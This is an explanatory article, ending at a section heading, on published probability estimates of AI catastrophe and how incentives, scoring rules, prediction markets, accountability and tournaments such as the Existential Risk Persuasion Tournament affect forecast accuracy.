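# Incentives and accuracy of probability estimates for unprecedented AI risks

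## Probability estimates for events that have never happened

A probability estimate for an AI catastrophe is the probability someone assigns to artificial intelligence causing harm above a certain size before a certain date. Executives, researchers, expert panels and competitive forecasters publish such estimates, and AI models now generate them too. Traders and insurers imply them through the prices they accept. People in the field use the informal term p(doom) for one person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

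No AI catastrophe on the scale these estimates describe has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability by counting past cases, and no estimate has been checked against an outcome. Many people who give these estimates also gain or lose from how others respond to them, through investment, regulation or their reputation for foresight.

### Numbers in public use

One of the most quoted figures comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked him for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance "that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He did not specify a date or the size of the harm. Two years earlier, Fortune (2023) had quoted him on a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this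 will go wrong", which also lacked a date and a size of harm.

Others then gave the phrase more specific meanings. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to cover anything "large enough to threaten societal systems". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported the figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, with a link to the Axios article. That article provides some basis for the extinction part, since it explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but none for the time frame.

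On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arising from AI systems that improve their own successors.

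This estimate specifies both a harm (everyone dies) and a horizon (about September 2036), but within roughly a week it was being repeated with the wrong horizon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post correctly but a few lines later gives the 10% as the risk "by 2030". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) uses the same date. Readers probably conflated Coxon's "end of the decade" with Hubinger's "next decade". The error is substantial because, if a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, only about 4.3 of the 10 percentage points fall before the end of 2030, and fewer if the danger depends on systems that nobody has built yet.

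| Who | When stated | Probability | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | August 2026 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | No date |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | Before September 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom" | No date |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 |
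| Median member of an expert panel | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 |

Hinton's and Yampolskiy's figures come from Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Scribner points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The panel in the last row belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how much the threshold matters. The median expert gives a 2% chance to the catastrophe in the table by 2050, but a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the same year.

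### Degrees of belief and frequencies

Some probabilities come from counting. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, wanted the chance of a natural pandemic that kills a million people or more in the following ten years. The record held four in the last hundred years: COVID, HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of the 1950s and 1960s. At 4% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − (1 − 4/100)¹⁰ = 0.335, or 33.5%.

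The forecasters' own judgements ranged from 10% to 30% and averaged 22%. Even the count depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases whose frequency serves as a guide. The Spanish flu of 1918 fell just outside the window, and extending the window to 106 years to include it raises the estimate to about 38%.

AI has never caused human extinction, and if it had, no one would be left to record it. Shendruk contrasts this with rain and plane crashes, which forecasters can estimate from physics or a century of records. A probability of AI extinction therefore has to be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly one person expects the event given what that person knows. A lottery comparison defines this exactly. Someone's probability for an event is 10% if they are indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if they draw the only black ball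 from a bag of ten. Two people with different information, or different hunches about the same information, can hold different degrees of belief without either having made an arithmetical mistake.

Forecasters' estimates must still follow the rules of probability. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to one, and a narrow event can't be more probable than a wider event that contains it. The second rule shows that some of the disagreement in the table is real and not just a difference in definitions. Any AI that kills all humans by 2036 has also killed more than a tenth of them by 2050, so Hubinger is committed to a probability above 10% for an event to which the panel's median expert gives 2%. Amodei's 25% can't be compared with these estimates because it isn't clear which event it refers to.

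A degree of belief also has consequences for how its holder should act. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician new to the subject, imagines coming to accept a 30% chance of extinction within five years, which he says is not an extreme view in some circles. He asks whether he could then look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. The expected benefit also supports making that effort, since lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation.

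That multiplication works only if the number is a belief its owner would act on, and some of the people who give numbers disown them. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Inside a laboratory, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A speaker who means that would perhaps be just as content with three black balls in a hundred, or thirty. (Some critics go further, among them Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, who objects that any percentage here implies an expertise that nobody has.)

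### How to score a forecast

A single degree of belief is hard to prove wrong. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance has said it probably won't happen, so they aren't proved wrong when it doesn't. Accuracy can be measured only over many forecasts, and only after resolution, when the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied how badly experts predict, had a remedy, which Harford (2026) summarizes in *The problem with P(doom)* as tying the forecast to an objective measure, then setting a deadline and waiting. Warnings in words lack an objective measure. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), but no one could score that warning for accuracy.

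Good forecasts have two separate virtues. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a forecaster gives 20%, about 20% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, and two of the ten events take place. (These figures are invented.)

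| Forecaster | The two events that happened | The eight that did not | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% each | 20% each | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| B | 50% each | 50% for two, 0% for six | 0.100 | 0.277 |
| C | 90% each | 50% each | 0.202 | 0.576 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who knew only that about a fifth of such events happen would give the same answers. Forecaster B is calibrated and does make that distinction. Forecaster C ranks every event correctly but gives 50% to eight events, none of which occur.

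The scores in the last two columns reward both virtues at once. With N questions, a stated probability pᵢ for each, and an outcome oᵢ that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ [oᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both scores. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite score.

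Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let q be the forecaster's real belief and r the probability they report. The expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report. The first is never negative and is zero only when r = q, so reporting q minimizes the expected penalty. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be q + r(1 − 2q), and anyone who believed the probability was 10% would do best to report zero.

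The outcome of a single rare event is weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If the event has not happened by 2036, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance had put 90% on that outcome, and a forecaster who gave it 1% had put 99% on it, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. Telling a 3% forecaster from a 0.3% forecaster takes roughly a hundred independent questions, because if 3% is right, the chance that none of the hundred events happens is about 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. It found that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration even on this question, which is less exotic than extinction.

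Forecasts of human extinction pose a further problem that more data would not solve, because a forecaster can be scored only if someone survives to do the scoring. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports r, the expected quadratic penalty includes only the outcome in which extinction does not happen. It is therefore (1 − q)r², which is smallest at r = 0. A scoring rule that is proper for floods and elections thus gives every forecaster an incentive to report zero for extinction, whatever they believe. Using a lower threshold, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, mostly avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer it.

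### What an incentive can change

Incentives can affect how honestly forecasters report their estimates, how much effort they put into them, and who makes a forecast at all. Fixing a problem with one of these may not fix problems with the others.

Take honesty. Forecasters nearly always have interests besides their score. Suppose a scoring rule costs a forecaster k times the Brier score, and that each unit by which the reported probability goes up also brings an outside gain of b. The best report is then no longer q but

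r = q + b/(2k).

When a speaker benefits from causing alarm, b is positive and the reported probability rises above the speaker's belief; it falls below when the speaker benefits from reassuring people. A public statement that will not be scored has k close to zero, so only conscience and the fear of looking foolish keep the report near the belief. For AI developers, even the sign of b is disputed. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many readers took it for fear marketing, as Axios reported. Critics also accuse the laboratories of inviting regulation that would suit the dominant firms. Coxon, by contrast, wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press to sound sensible, and express more fear in private. Both accusations may be true, of different people or at different times, so a reader who knows that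 a speaker has an interest still does not know whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

A forecaster's reputation is no substitute for a score either. Harford gives the example of Roger Babson, an economic forecaster of the early twentieth century who prospered by heavily advertising the predictions that came true.

A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report their honest estimates, even if those are guesses. Getting them to read, build models and check their reasoning also takes a reward that grows noticeably as they learn more, and under the Brier score, which uses squared error, the reward barely grows for rare events. A forecaster who reports 0.3% when research would have led them to 3% worsens their expected Brier score by about 2.5% and their expected logarithmic score by nearly a third. A tournament that uses the Brier score for questions about small probabilities therefore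 gives forecasters little reason to work on them.

Who takes part can change the average estimate even if nobody changes their mind. A voluntary survey about extinction attracts people who already think about extinction, while a market attracts people who believe the current price is wrong. A company's staff includes only people who were willing to join and have not resigned. Axios reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This may be because senior people know more, or because worried people stay and are promoted.

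### Who makes the estimates

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Few producers of AI risk estimates are fully independent, and their interests differ considerably.

Tournament forecasters compete for prizes and a record of accuracy, and lose little except their rank when they are wrong. Members of expert panels stake even less money, although their panel's report may affect the funding and regulation of their own field. AI models have nothing to gain or lose from their forecasts, but the companies that train them do. All four models behind the Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts of September 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Risk modellers, who split a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one, gain influence when a government or company adopts their model, and seldom face consequences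 for a wrong input.

Traders bet money on their estimates, but a payout after human extinction is worth nothing to them. Insurers lose money if they price a risk too low and customers if they price it too high, but they cannot lose more than their capital, however large the disaster. Developers estimate the danger of products they sell. A high estimate may drive away customers and lead a government to refuse permission, while a low one may lose them the trust of the safety researchers they employ.

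## Experiments on payment and accountability in forecasting

Economists commonly expect people to forecast better when their own money is at risk. The idea is appealing for AI risk, where people can state any probability without losing money if they are wrong. Researchers have tested it mostly on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, 100 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 65 then implies a probability of about 65%. Some of these markets use real money and others use play money, so researchers can compare their accuracy.

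### Real money and play money

In *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) made the first direct comparison of real-money and play-money markets. They recorded prices for 208 American football games between September and December 2003 on two websites. TradeSports, a betting exchange in Ireland, took real money, and an average of $7,530 changed hands on each contract. NewsFutures gave its members play money, and about 100 of them traded on a typical game. The researchers entered each site's last price before noon on game day in an online contest, where 1,947 people gave their own probabilities for the same games and competed under a version of the Brier score.

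| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) | Average of the contestants' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability given to the losing team | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.443 |
| Brier score | 0.219 | 0.218 | 0.227 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.649 |
| Rank after 14 weeks | 12th | 11th | 39th |

Lower numbers are better in every row. Football is hard to predict (assigning every team a 50% chance of winning gives a Brier score of 0.25), but both markets beat about 99% of the contestants. The difference between the two markets could easily be due to chance.

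Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors suspected that two effects had cancelled out. Real money gives people a reason to do research, but it also gives the most influence to whoever has the most to bet, who may have inherited the money. On a play-money site, members can get rich only by predicting correctly. Some NewsFutures members had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance, so their opinions moved prices far more than a newcomer's.

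The experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of money, for two reasons. First, NewsFutures traders had something to gain, since the richest could bid their play money for prizes worth a few hundred dollars each month. The experiment therefore compared traders who risked a loss with traders who hoped for a small prize. Second, football already has huge betting markets and daily press coverage, as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues acknowledged. Play-money traders could look up the odds from real-money betting. Prices on the two sites differed by 3.4 points on average, which the researchers took as a sign that traders weren't all copying the bookmakers, but some copying is likely. Someone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has no comparable odds to consult.

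Real-money markets did better than play-money markets in two later studies. *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found them significantly more accurate for events outside sport. This may be because play-money traders depend on public odds, which are scarcer for those events.

Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, avoided a weakness of earlier work, which had compared different websites with different users. They analysed 44,169 trading observations from iPredict, a single platform that offered both real-money and play-money contracts. Across all contracts, play money was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Among contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. The results presumably differed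 because the play-money contracts in the full set covered events that were easier to predict.

In *Incentives in prediction markets*, Wolk and Peeters (2012) looked at whether real-money and play-money prices moved together, not which were more accurate. In four markets on the 2008 US presidential election, the two kinds of prices followed different trends for a substantial share of the contracts, even though one trader was working to keep them in line, so the kind of money does affect the forecast. In *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi judge the research as a whole inconclusive. Their own real-money market on 55 geopolitical events in 2023 and 2024 was well calibrated, but there was no matching play-money market to compare it with.

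The newest comparison comes from Hypermind, which runs play-money markets and so has a stake in the result. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) compares the company's record with those of the two largest real-money platforms. Servan-Schreiber was also chief executive of NewsFutures at the time of the football experiment. Hypermind's 1,141 markets, mostly on elections and geopolitics, had an average Brier score of 0.119 halfway through their lives, compared with 0.165 for Polymarket and 0.199 for Kalshi. Sport is hard to forecast and Hypermind has little of it, so Servan-Schreiber recalculated the rivals' scores using Hypermind's mix of topics, which brought Polymarket's to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151.

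That adjustment accounts for the difference between politics and sport, but not between easy and hard political questions. The platforms rarely list identical questions, and the rivals' scores are based on 259 and 183 markets, chosen because other platforms had asked something similar. Anyone can get a low Brier score on easy questions. Servan-Schreiber therefore claims only that the three platforms' scores are in the same range, which the data support. Hypermind also achieved its score cheaply, paying its best traders €72,000 over 12 years, or about €63 per market.

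Together, these studies suggest that risking real money improves forecasts a little when forecasters have no public odds to copy, and that a small prize provides most of the benefit.

### A month's income for a right answer

Perhaps the stakes in these markets were too low to change how people think. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested much larger stakes with 1,236 students in Nairobi, using problems that reliably lead people into four well-known errors. They offered some students a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer and others 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income.

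One of these errors matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who do not. A woman tests positive. The probability that she has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078, or 7.8%.

Most people answer far too high because they neglect the base rate, the 1% from which the calculation starts. About 11% of answers to problems of this kind came within five percentage points of the truth with the ordinary bonus, compared with about 8% with a bonus a hundred times larger, a difference that may well be due to chance. The students did try harder for the larger bonus, spending 39% more time on each question across all the tasks.

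High pay clearly improved performance on only one task, a pair of trick questions in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. Enke and colleagues conclude that high pay makes people distrust their first impulse but does not give them a method they lack. Spending another minute on a problem was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in the chance of solving it.

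Before the results were published, 68 researchers, some of them professional experimental economists, predicted them in a contest that offered $100 for the best set of predictions. On average, they expected performance to be about a quarter higher with the ordinary bonus than with none, and to rise by another quarter with the very large bonus. More than half of their predictions fell outside the margin of error around the true result. Nine in ten of those were too high, so the researchers tended to overestimate the effect of payment even though they were competing for a prize for accuracy.

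### Choosing the forecasters

Prediction markets reward accuracy through trading profits, while prediction polls ask people for probabilities and score the answers. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), a team that included Philip Tetlock randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one method or the other and compared their forecasts of 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the poll answers. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and corrected the average for miscalibration.

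The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the comparison left out the superforecasters, so superforecasters can't explain the polls' success. Strijbis and colleagues object that the market offered no financial reward and that the organisers gave the poll teams more encouragement. Both objections are fair, so the experiment cannot show how a well-funded market would have done.

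Traders also knew things they didn't express in their trades. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked market participants to state their beliefs directly as well as trade. Combining those stated beliefs with the market prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

Who takes part seems to matter more than whether they forecast through a market or a poll. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested both systems with elite forecasters and with a crowd about three times as large that had not reached that level. Most of the elite forecasters had finished in the top 2% of an earlier season. The market and the poll were statistically tied. The elite groups beat the larger crowds under both systems, and by much more than the gap between the systems. High scores in the market and in the poll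 were equally good for identifying elite forecasters.

This suggests another reason play money does so well. Much of the value of keeping score may come from showing whose opinion deserves weight, and play money does that as well as real money. But identifying good forecasters takes many resolved questions.

### Answering for accuracy or for reasoning

Forecasters can also lose standing, a promotion or a budget. Psychologists study these pressures as accountability, which the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) breaks down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. These details matter because accountability does not always help. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock included cases where it had no effect or made performance worse. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that it almost always changes decisions, but not always for the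 better, since people sometimes adopt the views of whoever will judge them. Laboratory experiments usually hide the audience's opinion for this reason, but a researcher who publishes a probability of AI catastrophe generally knows what colleagues, funders or an employer would like it to be.

Intelligence analysts have long worked under this kind of pressure. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a game of "accountability ping-pong", in which critics blame agencies for both false alarms and missed events, even when nobody could have predicted the outcome. One response is to hedge. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), cites earlier evidence that intelligence forecasts are more underconfident (too close to 50%) on important policy matters than on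 lesser ones, and offers accountability pressure as a possible cause. Because the probability of a rare disaster is well below 50%, analysts who hedge for fear of blame may overstate it.

The largest experiment on accountability took place inside a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, the Good Judgment Project, the team behind the superforecasters, had 1,850 volunteers forecast up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone took the same 90-minute training. The organisers then randomly assigned people to outcome accountability (having to answer for accuracy), process accountability (having to answer for how they reasoned) or an equal mix of the two.

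Half of the process score was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated each written explanation on its usefulness and how well it applied the training. A separate group of volunteers answered the same questions without accountability or feedback.

| What forecasters had to answer for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
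|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |
| Reasoning and accuracy equally | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.28 |

(These scores run from 0 to 2, because the organisers added up the squared errors for every possible answer. For a yes-or-no question that doubles the usual figure.)

The first row calls for caution because its forecasters had volunteered through a different route and had no training. The lack of training probably doesn't explain their poor results, since a further comparison found no significant difference between trained and untrained people who were accountable for accuracy. But the first-row forecasters also never learned their scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accountability from the effect of feedback.

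The comparisons in the other three rows used random assignment, so they are more trustworthy. Among individuals, those held accountable for accuracy and those held accountable for reasoning did about equally well on the early questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. One would expect this if they were learning from results, which came in about three times a month.

Judging forecasters by their reasoning made them more persuasive but not more accurate. Their written explanations led other forecasters to change their minds 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for explanations by people judged only on accuracy. Readers who changed their minds gained no more accuracy from one group's explanations than from the other's.

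### Prizes that reward misreporting

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that several forecasting sites had scoring rules that were not proper. One was Good Judgment Open, the public site from which the company Good Judgment recruits superforecasters. The sites multiplied the Brier score by the share of the time a question was open during which the forecaster had a prediction in place. The flaw appears when a question closes early.

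Suppose someone believes that an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and that otherwise the question will stay open for a year and resolve as "no". They report a probability p for two weeks and then switch to zero. If the event happens, the question closes at once, and the penalty of (1 − p)² counts in full, because those two weeks turned out to be the question's whole life. If it does not happen, the penalty of p² applies to only two weeks out of 52. The expected penalty is

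0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest when p is about 74%. Honesty costs 0.081 in expectation and the false report only 0.026. Dividing by the planned length of the question in both cases would make honesty the best policy again.

The distortion can be even larger for rarer events. If a forecaster sees a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance after that, the best first-day report is about 88%. (The paper prints 99.86%, apparently because the calculation enters 1% as 1.) Sempere and Lawsen point out that a question about nuclear war at the start of the Cuban missile crisis would have had this form. They doubt that forecasters exploit the rule deliberately, but they show that the crowd's early probabilities were too high, as the rule encourages, on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. One forecaster was open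 about a motive for exploiting the rule. Commenting on a question that could resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only years later, this person expected not to "care about my Foretell predictions" by the later date (Foretell was another site with the same scoring rule).

Even under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can gain by misreporting their probabilities if only the top few win prizes. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest between 30 ordinary players and one who knew the true probabilities. When this perfect forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting the forecast on one question raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten or more questions, distorting any single forecast helped much less.

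Rare events make this worse. In a hypothetical contest, a hundred forecasters all know that an event has a 5% chance, and the best score on that one question wins a prize, with ties broken by lot. If everyone else reports 5%, a player who reports 4% wins if the event doesn't happen, so the players undercut one another until they reach zero. Once everyone reports zero, a player does better by reporting 100%, because they alone win if the event happens. The forecasts settle when five players report 100% and ninety-five report zero, which gives each player a 1% chance of the prize. Nobody reports what they believe, and although the average forecast is still 5%, the median is zero.

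Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. A forecaster who publishes a good argument helps competitors and so reduces their own expected winnings, even if the argument improves the combined forecast. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, and its organisers eventually required every participant to publish at least three comments. A top-ten forecaster on the site told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, particularly in tournaments with prize money, after "realizing that it’s better for me not to share".

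### The cost of a tenfold error

The Brier score's weak incentive to get small probabilities right is easiest to see in money. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected Brier loss from this error is

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

If a sponsor puts $1,000 on the score, so that each full point costs the forecaster $1,000, the tenfold error costs about 8 cents. Nobody would spend an afternoon reading to save 8 cents. Under the logarithmic score the expected loss is

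0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0141,

or about $14. The averages hide how differently the two possible outcomes treat the forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 1%.

| Rule, at $1,000 a point | Disaster happens (1% chance) | No disaster (99% chance) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Loses $17.90 | Gains 10 cents | Loses 8 cents |
| Logarithmic score | Loses $2,303 | Gains $9.05 | Loses $14.07 |

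Under both rules, the forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten gets the better score 99 times out of 100. The logarithmic rule offsets this with a heavy loss in the remaining case, but only if the sponsor can collect the money. Someone who had said 0.1% would owe $6,908 in total if the disaster struck, and few volunteers would enter a tournament on those terms.

The Brier score also penalizes overestimating a small probability far more than underestimating it by the same factor. Saying 10% when the truth is 1% costs $8.10 on average, a hundred times as much as saying 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, the overestimate costs $71, about five times as much as the underestimate. A forecaster with a definite belief still does best to report it. But many people have only a vague sense that a risk is small, and they learn from a Brier-scored tournament that rounding down costs almost nothing while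 rounding up costs much more. Low estimates of AI risk from people with excellent Brier scores therefore deserve some care, since making estimates ten times too low would have hurt those scores very little.

### From football games to rare events

The Nairobi result probably applies best to estimates of AI risk. Anyone could calculate the answers to those problems from the information given, yet most students did not use the base rate even with a month's income at stake. An AI catastrophe has no agreed base rate, so there is little reason to think that higher pay alone would fix forecasters' reasoning.

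The market results are harder to extend to low probabilities, because they come mostly from questions where either outcome was plausible. Few football games have a team with a 1% chance of winning. On Kalshi, 88% of the contracts in Servan-Schreiber's calibration data had prices between 45% and 50%, so the platform's good average calibration is weak evidence of how far to trust a price of 1%. A direct test of 1% forecasts would need about 300 independent questions, three times as many as a test of 3% forecasts. The 2014–15 tournament had 137 questions in total.

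The forecast horizon also matters. The accountability experiment's organisers thought their findings were most relevant to forecasts 12 to 24 months ahead. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi used only contracts that settled within months, partly because traders put a low value on money they will receive in the distant future. Polls had their biggest advantage over markets at the start of long questions. This is some reason to prefer polls for events decades away, but even the longest of those questions was short compared with the 2050 horizon that some AI risk panels use.

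Accountability loses the most effectiveness on long-range questions. Holding forecasters accountable for accuracy worked because they regularly learned the outcomes, but people forecasting events in 2050 won't learn the outcomes for most of their careers. They can still be held accountable for their reasoning, but in the tournament this produced less accurate forecasts and more persuasive explanations. Readers of a well-argued report on AI risk could be persuaded by a less accurate forecast in much the same way as the forecasters who found those explanations convincing.

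Organisers can still use short-term questions to find skilled forecasters and then ask them about rare disasters, but none of these experiments tested whether the skill transfers. Organisers also cannot wait for the outcome before rewarding forecasters, so they have looked for substitutes, such as paying them for how well they predict another skilled group's answers.

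## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 to 2025

The largest trial of such a substitute on questions of human survival was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock helped design it. The participants, 89 superforecasters (generalists with proven records on short-term questions) and 80 experts, estimated how likely AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers were to kill much or all of humanity by dates up to 2100. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good forecasters of near-term events held any particular view of distant ones.

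### Rules and rewards

Tetlock's team asked recruits for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. The recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered each person between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Someone who worked only three hours a week and was paid the minimum would still earn at least $40 an hour.

Experts qualified through their publications and work history, and only about 30 of the 80 specialised in AI. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

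The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and later worked in teams, where they exchanged written comments, revised their forecasts and drafted a joint summary of the arguments on each side. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, recalled that there were 59 questions and that the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15.

The rewards depended on how soon a question would resolve. Participants could earn money in the usual way for accurate forecasts of near-term events. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. They also gave prizes for written reasons that moved other people's forecasts in the right direction. (In the 2014–15 accountability experiment, judging forecasters by their reasoning had made them more persuasive but not more accurate,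 so this prize carried some risk.)

### Predicting the other team

Under reciprocal scoring, the organisers take forecasters with good records and split them at random into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone answers the same question. The organisers then find each team's median and penalize each forecaster by the squared distance between their answer and the *other* team's median:

penalty = (own forecast − other team's median)²

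Suppose two teams of five estimate the probability that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100. (These figures are invented.)

| Team | Forecasts | Median | Smallest penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 12% | 3% | (3 − 4)² = 1 | (12 − 4)² = 64 |
| South | 0.5%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 20% | 4% | (4 − 3)² = 1 | (20 − 3)² = 289 |

The organisers can pay out the same day, which also removes the incentive to report zero for extinction.

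Forecasters who only have to guess what South will answer may still have a reason to think hard about AI. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue that the best way to predict careful people is to work out the answer carefully oneself, though they admit that forecasters won't automatically do this. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, reaching 100 million takes a quick search, and reaching 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three settle on any one of these numbers, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect to reach the same answer as Anna if they do it too, 500 million is the only number that can win.

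A more general version of the argument assumes that each forecaster who studies a question gets a noisy hint, θᵢ, about the true answer, θ. More effort makes the hint less noisy. The forecaster reports f and tries to minimize

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + cost of effort,

where f̄ is the average of everyone's reports, α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best report is a weighted average of two guesses:

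f = (α × best guess of θ + π × best guess of f̄) / (α + π).

If everyone's hints are unbiased, then θᵢ is the forecaster's best guess of both the truth and the average report. The forecaster should therefore report θᵢ, which is what they believe. A larger prize makes it worth working harder for a better hint.

### Tests against real outcomes

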